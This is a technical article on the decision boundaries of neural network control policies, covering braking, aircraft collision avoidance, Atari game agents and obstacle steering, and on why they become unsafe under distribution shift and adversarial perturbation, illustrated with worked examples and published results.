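# Decision boundaries of neural network policies and their unsafe behaviour under distribution shift

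## Neural network policies, decision boundaries and unsafe states

A neural network policy uses a neural network to choose a machine's next action from what the machine observes. Engineers train such policies to play games, steer robots, drive cars and keep unmanned aircraft apart. Over most of its input, a policy responds to similar situations with the same action, but at its decision boundaries a very small difference in the situation changes the action. A boundary in the wrong place produces a wrong action, and because the machine must then act from the resulting situation, one wrong action can lead to a collision. Testing may miss such a fault for a long time if the situations that expose it are rare, but a change in the surroundings, called distribution shift, can make them common.

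### The policy and the loop around it

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle on a straight road. The *state* is the condition of the car and everything relevant around it at one moment, here mostly the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle. The *observation* is the sensor data about that state, such as a camera image or a slightly noisy distance reading. It can leave out relevant facts, like ice on the road. The *policy* is the rule that maps the observation to an *action*, here braking or continuing. Engineers usually call the policy of a physical machine a *controller*. When the observation reveals the whole state, theorists write the policy as a function of the state, as in the formulas below.

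The car repeats this several times a second. Each action changes its position and speed, these determine the next observation, and the policy acts on that. Policy and environment together form a *closed loop*. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, modelled automatic emergency braking along these lines. A controller sets braking and acceleration from the car's velocity and its distance to an obstacle, a camera with an image classifier detects the obstacle, and the car has to stay more than 5 metres away from it. (The neural network in their model is the classifier. The controller that decides when to brake is a separate component.)

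Most verification research has studied the network alone, which is much easier than studying it together with the system it controls. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, criticize work on ACAS Xu for this. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the version they discuss replaces a large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Researchers typically check properties such as whether the networks command a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide even if the networks have this property, because a collision also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn command and on what the networks advise in the following seconds.

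### Where the action changes

A policy with a fixed list of actions is *discrete*. Its network computes a score for each action, and the machine carries out the action with the highest score. In one common family of methods the score $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that will follow if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes the resulting choice as

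$$a^*(s) = \operatorname{argmax}_a Q(s,a),$$

the action with the largest $Q$ in that state. Suppose that 60 metres from the obstacle the car's network gives continuing a score of 8 and braking a score of 5, and that at 35 metres the scores are 4 and 6. Somewhere in between they are equal, so that the action margin, the gap between the best score and the second best, is zero. That point lies on the decision boundary.

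Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, gives an exact definition. Each action $a$ has a region $\mathcal{R}_a = \{s : \pi(s) = a\}$, the set of states in which the policy $\pi$ takes that action. The regions fill the state space and do not overlap. The decision boundary between actions $a$ and $b$ is

$$\Gamma_{ab} = \overline{\mathcal{R}_a} \cap \overline{\mathcal{R}_b},$$

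where the bar adds to a region the points on its edge. In words, a state is on the boundary if there are states arbitrarily close to it where the policy does $a$ and others, just as close, where it does $b$. Pokou studies optimal policies, but optimality plays no part in the definition, which fits any trained network that picks from a finite list.

For the car, the boundary is a curve in the plane of distance and speed. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second and the car has to stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle. Stopping from a speed $v$ takes $v^2/16$ metres, so the car has to start braking at a distance of at least $d = v^2/16 + 5$ metres. This minimum is 30 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and just over 61 metres at 30 metres per second. The trained policy's boundary depends on training, and might be at 40 metres for a speed of 20 metres per second.

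In many classical problems, such as managing a stock of goods or a queue, the optimal policy has only one or a few thresholds. Training a network does not guarantee this simple structure. The states in which the network chooses a given action can form several disconnected regions, so a car might brake at 40 metres, continue at 38 and brake again at 36. Pokou uses the number of these regions as one measure of a policy's complexity.

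A region can also extend further in some directions than in others. *STACHE* (2025), a method for explaining single decisions of a policy, starts from one state and collects all the states connected to it in which the policy takes the same action. In one example, a simulated taxi on a grid drives south. It would still drive south for many other positions of the passenger and the destination, but it would drive west if it started from a neighbouring square.

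A *continuous* policy outputs a number, such as a steering angle, and has no boundary in the strict sense. The equivalent is a narrow band of states across which the output changes steeply. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) note in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary feed-forward networks are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that the output can change by at most some fixed multiple of the change in the input. The steering angle therefore cannot jump, but it can change very quickly because the multiple may be enormous. If the angle swings from 2 to 15 degrees while an obstacle moves by a few centimetres, the car has for practical purposes switched to a different action. A discrete policy's scores also vary continuously, but its action switches suddenly because the last step selects the action with the highest score.

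### How training produces a policy

Most such policies are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after each action. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum of rewards. For the car, the reward might be slightly positive for every metre of progress and strongly negative for a collision. In imitation learning, someone records what a competent driver saw and did, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's actions match the recorded ones. In both cases, the training data cover only the states that the policy or the driver visited. The network still returns an action for every possible input, and in unfamiliar states that action depends on how the network generalises from its training data.

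### Unsafe sets, rare states and distribution shift

The *unsafe set* is the set of states that count as failure. For the car, it contains every state within 5 metres of the obstacle. Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu uses the standard definition of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no time remains before they lose vertical separation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define failure more broadly, as any violation of the specification that describes how the system should behave, so breaking a speed limit could also count. A closed loop is safe over a given period if no trajectory from the permitted starting states enters the unsafe set during that period. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) states the problem in the same way.

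Unsafe actions are harder to define than unsafe states. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step. This definition works in the paper's Frozen Lake test, a grid world with holes in the ice, because the agent has no momentum, but it works badly for a car. At 31 metres and 20 metres per second, the car can still stop in time. If it continues for another tenth of a second, it reaches 29 metres, which is well outside the unsafe set, but it can no longer stop in time. States like this form the losing set, and an action that enters it is a mistake even though the car has not yet reached an unsafe state.

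A *rare state* is one that the policy visits with very low probability in training and ordinary testing. For example, Bak and Tran simulated ACAS Xu encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with starting conditions drawn evenly from the whole operating range, and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17.07 encounters per batch ended in the unsafe set, or about one in 88,000. With the altitudes converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million, so most batches would have shown no failure. Corsi and colleagues, who trained thousands of agents on a grid game and on robot navigation, also found that the inputs that lead to faulty decisions may lie in small regions that a standard evaluation is likely to miss.

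How rare failures are, however, depends on the distribution of encounters as much as on the policy. The same-altitude failures in Bak and Tran's simulations mostly paired a slow aircraft, averaging 133 feet per second, with an intruder at nearly 1,000. Such pairings are rare when speeds are drawn uniformly from the full range, but would be much more common where slow drones and fast jets share airspace.

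*Distribution shift* is a difference between training and use in the starting states, the dynamics, the observations or the other agents, and hence in the states that the policy visits. Researchers use the term loosely. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) found it applied to mismatches in trajectories, in visited states and in datasets. They propose defining a shift as a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the policy's interaction with its environment, and treating unfamiliar states and poor performance as its consequences. Separating cause from effect in this way is useful because a policy can also meet unfamiliar states when nothing outside it has changed. For instance, a policy trained on a fixed dataset may choose actions that lead to states the dataset barely covers.

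Rain can make the car's policy unsafe without changing the network or its decision boundary. If a wet road halves the braking force, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres instead of 25, and the car has to start braking at 55 metres. The policy with its boundary at 40 metres was comfortably safe on the dry road but now comes too close every time. Other shifts leave the correct boundary unchanged but take the machine into states where training never fitted the policy. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* also lists sensor noise and the behaviour of other agents among the disturbances that can make such a system fail.

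### Sensitivity, error and harm

A policy can be sensitive to small changes in its input without being wrong in any state, and it can be wrong in some states without the closed-loop system causing harm. Sensitivity, error and harm therefore each need their own evidence, but discussions of fragile networks often conflate them.

Researchers have studied sensitivity the most. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes its opposite, robustness, as the requirement that small perturbations to the input should not change the output. This is a sensible requirement for every input to a face recognition program, but a policy that chooses between actions cannot meet it everywhere. A car that continues when far from an obstacle and brakes when near it has to switch at some distance, and close to that distance a tiny change in the reading flips the action. If the boundary is at 40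 metres, the car continues at a reading of 40.1 and brakes at 39.9. Both actions are fine on a dry road, where the car could wait until 30 metres to brake. An adversarial perturbation, a small change chosen to flip the policy's action, therefore does not by itself show that either action was a mistake.

A policy can also be wrong without being sensitive to small changes in its input. If the boundary were moved to 15 metres, the car would continue at 25 metres, when it should have braked long before. It would do the same at 24 or 26 metres, so the policy would pass a robustness test at that point.

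Whether an error leads to harm depends on the rest of the control loop. Dreossi and colleagues analyse their braking system twice, first assuming that the image classifier is always right and then assuming that it is always wrong. They search for the classifier's mistakes only in the conditions that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second, which they call the region of uncertainty. Elsewhere, the car either keeps its distance despite every misclassification or fails to keep it even with perfect perception. Policies also make harmless errors, such as braking for no reason on an empty road, which is bad driving but leaves the car well clear of the unsafe set.

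Harm can also occur without an obvious error by the network. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range at which the system becomes active or adding an advisory that forbids turning. Either would change both the networks and the design around them. In another encounter, the error is much clearer, because the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back.

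A third collision from the same study, which took 159 seconds to unfold, seems consistent with the claims. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −π to π. Both values mean straight behind, so the physical situation barely changed, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran call this discontinuity a strong candidate for the root cause, which is a fair description because they did not test what would have happened without it.

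Here the leap came from how engineers had encoded an angle, and the complexity of neural networks may not be what makes policies fail in general. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) compared deep networks with symbolic controllers, which compute their actions from short formulas that a person can read. The symbolic controllers had significantly more bad persistent solutions, which are trajectories along which the controller keeps performing poorly.

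Distribution shift can lead to unsafe behaviour through a series of steps, any of which might not occur. Training leaves the policy's decision boundary in the wrong place in a part of the state space that training rarely visited. A changed environment, or another agent behaving in an unfamiliar way, brings the machine there. The policy takes the wrong action, and the effects continue through the closed loop until the machine can no longer avoid the unsafe set.

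## How a network divides its inputs into actions

Training sets a network's weights, and the weights determine its decision boundary. Most of the policies discussed here are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result, $z$, if it is positive and zero if it is not, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. The scores of a ReLU network therefore consist of straight pieces joined together, which makes it possible to work out a small network's decision boundary by hand.

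### Linear regions and flat pieces

Suppose the car's network has one input, the gap $x$ to the obstacle in tens of metres, and three ReLUs. It computes

$$m(x) = 3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6),$$

where $m$ is the score for braking minus the score for continuing, so the car brakes when $m$ is positive. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is on at every positive gap. The other two switch on at 40 and 60 metres. As long as no unit switches, $m$ is a straight line:

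| Gap | Units on | $m(x)$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 m | 1 0 0 | $3 - x$ | brakes below 30 m, then continues |
| 40 to 60 m | 1 1 0 | $x - 5$ | continues up to 50 m, then brakes |
| over 60 m | 1 1 1 | $7 - x$ | brakes up to 70 m, then continues |

Each row is a *linear region*, a part of the input space in which the network computes one fixed linear function (strictly an affine one, because of the constant). The string of ones and zeros is the region's *activation pattern*. The car brakes below 30 metres, which is correct at 20 metres per second on a dry road, but it also brakes needlessly between 50 and 70 metres. Without the units that switch on at 40 and 60 metres, the network would compute $3 - x$ and the car would brake only below 30 metres.

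The decision boundary is different from the edges of the linear regions. The action changes at 30 metres, inside a linear region, while the slope of $m$ changes at 40 metres without changing the action.

The same reasoning works with any number of inputs. With two inputs, such as distance and speed, each unit in the first layer switches along a straight line, and these lines cut the plane into polygons. Units in later layers switch along lines that bend wherever they cross an edge from an earlier layer. Inside region $r$, the score of action $a$ is $w_{r,a} \cdot x + b_{r,a}$, where the weights $w_{r,a}$ come from multiplying the network's weight matrices together after deleting every unit that is off. Actions $a$ and $b$ tie where

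$$(w_{r,a} - w_{r,b}) \cdot x + (b_{r,a} - b_{r,b}) = 0.$$

This equation describes a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Only the part inside region $r$ belongs to the decision boundary, and many regions contain no such part. The boundary therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at the edges of the regions.

The car's correct boundary, $d = v^2/16 + 5$, is a curve, so a ReLU network can only approximate it. Suppose training covers speeds up to 20 metres per second, and beyond that speed the network extends the straight line tangent to the curve at that point. At 30 metres per second the car would start braking at 55 metres. It needs 56.25 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second. This error occurs because the network has too few bends, unlike the false braking in the three-unit network, which is caused by extra bends.

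### How finely training cuts the state space

The number of linear regions is usually proportional to the number of units, as David Rolnick and Boris Hanin found for image classifiers in 2019, although in theory it can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For policies, one might guess that training divides the state space most finely around the states the policy visits most, since smaller regions allow finer control. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues tested this guess in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using four simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or swim. They trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

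To count regions, the researchers joined the successive states of a run with straight lines and calculated exactly where each unit switched. They divided the number of these crossings by the number of units and the length of the path to get a density. Along the fixed path of the finished policy, the number of crossings rose by only about 50 per cent over training. Along the paths the policy took at each stage of training, the density fell because the paths grew longer. Paths of random actions ended up with densities in the same range.

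A second algorithm, soft actor-critic, gave different results early in training but similar ones later. A lunar landing task showed the usual moderate rise, while networks trained to imitate a finished policy showed no general rise. Cohan and colleagues conclude that a policy improves mainly because training fine-tunes the function it computes, and that the function's complexity along the policy's path does not grow much. They warn that most of their tasks were cyclic movements, which may not be typical.

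These results are evidence against the idea that training concentrates bends in the network's function around the states the policy visits. They are weaker evidence about decision boundaries, since crossing into another region need not change the preferred action, and these policies output continuous joint commands anyway. The similar density along random paths may matter more for safety, because it suggests that the function bends about as often in places the policy rarely visits, where the training data do little to determine how it bends.

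### The distance to the boundary

From here on, $m(s)$ stands for the action margin in state $s$, which in the three-unit network is the absolute value of $m(x)$. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses small margins to identify states close to a boundary "in action-value terms". The margin does not measure distance to the boundary in the input space, because multiplying every score by ten makes every margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

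To get a distance, one also needs to know how fast the margin changes. For a small change $\delta$ to the observation,

$$m(s + \delta) \approx m(s) + \nabla m(s) \cdot \delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla m(s)$ lists the rate at which the margin changes with each input. A change of a given length lowers the margin most if it points directly against the gradient, and it then lowers the margin by its length times $\|\nabla m(s)\|$. The action flips when the margin reaches zero, so the shortest change that flips it has a length of about

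$$d(s) \approx \frac{m(s)}{\|\nabla m(s)\|}.$$

At a gap of 35 metres, the three-unit network has a margin of 0.5 and a slope of size 1, so the formula puts the boundary 0.5 units, or 5 metres, away. The action does flip at 30 metres. The formula is exact if the margin stays linear up to the boundary, but can be wrong otherwise. If the unit that switches on at 40 metres switched on at 25 metres instead, the margin would turn upwards before it reached zero. Applied at 20 metres, the formula would still give a flip at 30 metres, but the car would brake at every gap from 20 to 100 metres.

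The number of inputs matters when a perturbation may change all of them a little. Suppose each input may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice moves every input by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin, and the effects add up:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{m(s)}{\sum_i |\partial m / \partial s_i|}.$$

A policy might have a margin of 1 and 28,224 pixel inputs, each with a range of 0 to 1 and a gradient of 0.01. Changing one pixel from black to white would move the margin by only 0.01. But the gradients add up to about 282, so changing every pixel by about 0.0035 would flip the action. That change is slightly less than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

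Random noise of the same size, which moves each pixel up or down by 0.0035, would typically change the margin by only about 0.006, because most of the effects cancel. The chosen perturbation changes it 168 times as much, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A policy can therefore cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still have a decision boundary very close to the input.

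The calculation assumes that the gradient on each pixel stays at 0.01 regardless of the number of pixels. If using four times as many pixels made each gradient a quarter as large, the sum and the required change would stay the same. A large number of inputs therefore makes a policy sensitive only if training does not shrink the gradients in proportion.

### Early attacks on game-playing policies

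The figure of 28,224 inputs comes from the Atari-playing policies in Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Their networks received the last four frames of a game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and others had developed for image classifiers. It calculates how a loss $J$ changes with each pixel, where $J$ is larger the less the policy favours its current action, and then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss:

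$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

For a linear function, this is the best perturbation under a limit on how much each pixel can change. Huang and colleagues say it succeeds on deep networks because these networks often learn "piece-wise linear functions with surprisingly large pieces".

"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tested small changes to the input image on four games and three training algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. A change this small disappears when the image is rounded to 256 grey levels, so an attacker would have to alter the network's input directly rather than the screen. When large changes to a few pixels were allowed instead, the best perturbation in one Pong frame was a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations calculated on one policy also worked on others trained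 for the same game, though less well.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared adversarial attacks on a Pong policy with random noise. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel made little difference to the score, whereas fast-gradient perturbations of 0.001 ruined it. Calculating a perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as calculating a new one each time. The direction that lowers the margin evidently changes little from one frame to the next.

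Kos and Song's paper also contains some of the first pictures of a policy's action regions. They shifted one Pong frame along the adversarial direction and a random perpendicular direction, and coloured each point of the resulting plane by the policy's action. The plane looked fragmented, with many small patches of different actions. It still did after they merged actions that have the same effect in the game, and retraining on noisy images seemed to fragment it further.

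These plots are weaker evidence than they look. They show only one plane through one frame. The policy was also stochastic, meaning it picks actions at random according to their probabilities, and the colour at each point shows the most common of seven draws. If two actions have probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, the less likely one comes up more often in seven draws about 39 per cent of the time. Even a smooth policy would therefore look speckled wherever two actions are nearly tied. Some of the fragments may well be real, but plotting the most probable action directly would have been a better test.

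### Sensitive directions that many states share

If a perturbation still works nine frames later, it might also work in a different run or even a different game. Korkmaz (2022) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment such as a game. She calls a direction highly sensitive if small shifts of the observation along it greatly reduce the total reward while random shifts of the same size do not. Using reward avoids counting action changes that do no damage.

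The method takes one random state from one run and calculates a direction in which the decision boundary is very close. It then adds the same small shift in that direction to every observation in another run. Korkmaz chose the size of the shift so that random noise of equal length had no significant effect. She measured the impact on a scale where 0 means no loss of score and 1 means a score as low as that from choosing the worst action every time. With one of her two ways of finding directions, the elastic-net method, the average impacts over ten runs were:

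| Game | New direction in every state | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

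In all six games, a single direction from a different game did far more damage than noise. The other method of finding directions, Carlini-Wagner, gave less consistent results. In BankHeist and TimePilot, for example, a direction from another game had no more effect than noise.

In JamesBond, one fixed direction did more harm than a new direction calculated for each state. The fixed direction kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the player from jumping far enough over obstacles, while the new directions pushed it towards a different action each time. In CrazyClimber, 71 per cent of the changed actions became the same action, and the player got stuck.

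Korkmaz also proves that a linear policy can have such directions. Suppose the policy takes the action with the largest score $w_a \cdot s$, and someone adds $\varepsilon w_b$ to the observation, where $w_b$ holds the weights of some action $b$. The score of $b$ rises by $\varepsilon\|w_b\|^2$. The score of any other action $a$ rises by $\varepsilon\, w_a \cdot w_b$, which is less than $\alpha\varepsilon\|w_b\|^2$ for some $\alpha$ below 1, provided the weight vectors are not too similar. So in every state, the score of $b$ rises by at least $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\|w_b\|^2$ more than any other score. If this exceeds the largest amount by which any action's score was above that of $b$ in any state, the policy takes $b$ everywhere. The reward collapses if $b$ is a bad choice in many important states. With many inputs, a random vector of the same length is nearly orthogonal to every weight vector,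 so it changes the scores little.

She attributes the shared directions to features that the games have in common, which help a policy predict reward but which tiny changes can alter. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) set pixels to zero one at a time and recorded the loss in estimated reward. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was most sensitive to changes in a part of the screen that the player cannot enter. The paper also found that changes below 1/255 per pixel could flip the chosen action, even in policies trained to resist such changes.

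For the 2024 paper, Korkmaz developed a way to summarise the sensitive directions of a whole run. It calculates the gradient $g_i$ of the loss in each visited state and finds the one direction that lines up best with all of them, which is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

A quotient between 0 and 1 measures how well the leading direction from one run accounts for the gradients of another. For two unmodified runs of the same game, it was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. Blurring the images lowered it to 0.27, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.08 respectively, and rotating them lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.34.

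The sensitive direction therefore recurs from run to run but depends on what the images look like. If the scores were one linear function of the whole image, the gradients would combine the same few weight vectors everywhere, and blurring should matter less, though it could still matter somewhat by changing which actions compete. These policies seem close to linear over a fairly wide range of similar images but not over all images. A perturbation found on clear images may also reveal little about where the policy is weak on blurred ones.

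### Is non-linearity the cause?

There are two common explanations for this sensitivity. The first is that deep networks are so non-linear that their decision boundaries are complicated and run close to almost every input. Korkmaz takes this view in the 2024 paper, attributing the sensitivity to "highly non-convex and complex deep neural manifolds". The second is that networks are too linear, so many small effects add up, as in the calculation with 28,224 pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) traces this "linear theory" to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015. The two explanations sometimes appear together, as in Korkmaz's 2024 paper, which also describes her earlier result as evidence of an "approximately linear structure" in deep policies.

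For policies, the evidence favours the linear explanation. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the current observation, so it would often fail if the gradient changed greatly within a thousandth of the pixel range. A single perturbation direction would be unlikely to work across hundreds of states if their gradients were unrelated. Korkmaz's proof shows that such directions do not require non-linearity.

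The main evidence against local linearity comes from Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*. They measured how small random changes to observations affected the policy's loss. If the loss were locally linear, increases and decreases would cancel, and the average effect would be near zero in every state. But the averages for ordinary and attacked observations were clearly different, and they conclude that the linear approximation fails in practice.

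This does not settle whether the scores are linear, because the loss would curve even if they were. The loss turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which bends it upwards, most strongly where two actions are nearly tied. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the observation at such a tie, so this effect alone might separate the two groups. However, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen attribute the difference to downward curvature in ordinary states. The exponential cannot produce downward curvature, so measuring it directly would be evidence that the scores are non-linear.

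Research on image classifiers gives the complex-boundary view more support. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the decision boundary closest to each of 100 small photographs from ten classes. They then repeated the search up to 50 times, each time at right angles to the directions already found. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly, which contradicts the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on sharp spikes of the boundary.

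This finding also does not fit a purely linear classifier. Once the search has used the direction straight towards a flat boundary, every direction at right angles to that one runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes there are at most nine flat boundaries around an image, so an exact search would run out after nine directions. The boundaries must therefore bend around the image. Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs to the training data, moved the boundary further away and made it flatter. Because the training changed curvature and sensitivity together, this result does not show that one causes the other.

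The effect of the number of inputs is also less clear than the simple calculation suggests. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same pictures to several resolutions and attacked a range of classifiers at each. Attacks needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions, so training evidently does not shrink the gradients enough to compensate. They leave open whether this comes from the data or from the design of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* objects that the number of inputs is fixed, so training cannot change it. It proposes instead the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that the network treats as the same thing. The linear formula is compatible with part of this objection, since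 training can change the gradients while the number of inputs stays the same.

Sensitivity does not require non-linearity, although non-linearity probably contributes to it in image classifiers. A linear policy could not, however, produce the false braking between 50 and 70 metres. If every score is a linear function of the observation, the states in which one action scores highest form an intersection of half-spaces, which is always a single connected piece. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* makes the same contrast between linear policies and neural ones, which can have curved or disconnected regions. A linear policy avoids isolated pockets of wrong actions, but it cannot follow the curve of the car's stopping distance, which could cause a collision at high speed.

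The three-unit network would pass a robustness test at a gap of 60 metres, in the middle of the range where it brakes falsely, because the nearest decision boundary is 10 metres away. The nearest boundary is also 10 metres away at a gap of 20 metres, where braking is correct. In a network with thousands of inputs, it may take formal verification even to find a region where the network acts wrongly like this.

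## When two opposite actions are both safe

Better training could remove the false braking in the three-unit network, but other decision boundaries come from the task itself. A vehicle can avoid an obstacle in its path by steering left or right, but driving straight, the action halfway between, ends in a collision. The policy has to switch from steering left to steering right somewhere among the possible positions.

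The boundary between steering left and steering right around an obstacle is more dangerous than the boundary between braking and not braking. If a car starts to brake early, it can brake, release and brake again because of a noisy sensor without harm. Steering left or right is also safe if the car keeps to one direction, but alternating between them takes it straight ahead into the obstacle.

### Why there is always a dividing line

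A ring of vehicles surrounds a round obstacle in a field, and their target lies outside the ring. Every vehicle follows the same rule, which sets its speed and direction from its position alone. The rule is continuous, so vehicles that are close together receive similar commands. Neighbours therefore stay neighbours, and the ring can stretch and bend but cannot tear. If every vehicle reached the target, the ring would end up as a small loop there, no longer surrounding the obstacle. A ring that cannot tear can only get there by crossing the obstacle, so at least one vehicle must hit the obstacle or fail to reach the target.

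*Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) describes the general result that a continuous rule that depends only on the current position cannot bring every start to one stable target unless the free space has the same basic shape as a space without obstacles. Otherwise the rule has extra equilibria, points away from the target where the vehicle stands still. One classical method treats the field as a landscape with hills at the obstacles and its lowest point at the target, and the vehicle moves downhill. Even in a well-designed landscape, each obstacle leaves a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass. A vehicle that approaches exactly along the ridge stops there, while one slightly to either side moves away. The starts that lead to a saddle form a line, so without noise a random start has zero probability of lying on it.

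The designer can choose where the dividing line runs. If the rule sends every approaching vehicle to the left, the line runs outwards from the right-hand side of the obstacle instead. Vehicles just short of the line turn back and take the long way round, while vehicles just past it continue to the target. This may be safer than a line directly in front of the obstacle, but it makes some vehicles travel further.

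### Steering with a continuous policy

Let $y$ be the vehicle's sideways offset from the centre line, positive to the left, and let the steering $u$ run from −1 (fully right) to 1 (fully left). A simple continuous policy is

$$u = \tanh(k\,y),$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. Suppose that at the last point where the vehicle can still get past the obstacle, it needs $|u|$ to be at least 0.5. Since $\tanh(0.55)$ is about 0.5, the vehicle fails if

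$$|y| < \frac{0.55}{k}.$$

Steering earlier in the approach moves some vehicles out of this band in time, but a vehicle exactly on the centre line receives a steering command of 0 all the way to the obstacle.

A larger $k$ narrows the band but makes the steering react more strongly to errors in the measured offset. If the reading can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst error makes the vehicle seem closer to the centre line than it is, and the band grows to $\varepsilon + 0.55/k$ on each side. With errors of up to 0.1, this gives:

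| $k$ | Half-width of the band, no error | Half-width, worst error | Largest false command on the centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The worst-case band is at least as large as the error for every value of $k$. At $k = 50$ the policy is practically a switch, and an error of 0.1 can turn the steering fully to either side.

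### A learned policy that crashes

In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a reinforcement learning agent that developed such a switch. Their simulated vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 through a 3-by-3 area, with an obstacle between it and the target at (3, 0). The policy sets only the sideways speed, to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is highest at the target and symmetric about the centre line. The policy is a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the scores $Q(s,a)$.

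Roughly speaking, the trained policy steers left when $y$ is positive and right when $y$ is negative. Its *critical points* lie around (0.4, 0). A state is a critical point if, arbitrarily close to it, there are states from which the vehicle passes the obstacle on the left and others from which it passes on the right.

De Priester and colleagues tested the policy by adding noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measurement of $y$ and starting the vehicle from three positions. From $y = 0.15$ it passed the obstacle on the left, and from $y = -0.15$ on the right. From $y = 0$ it crashed. An error of 0.1 cannot change the sign of a reading at 0.15, but at 0 it can do so at every step. Each time the vehicle moves a little to one side, a wrong reading can send it back while it keeps moving toward the obstacle.

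Arbitrarily small noise can keep a vehicle close to the line dividing the two actions. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) states this formally for vehicles that follow a smooth landscape. However small the permitted error, some sequence of errors within that limit keeps the vehicle there.

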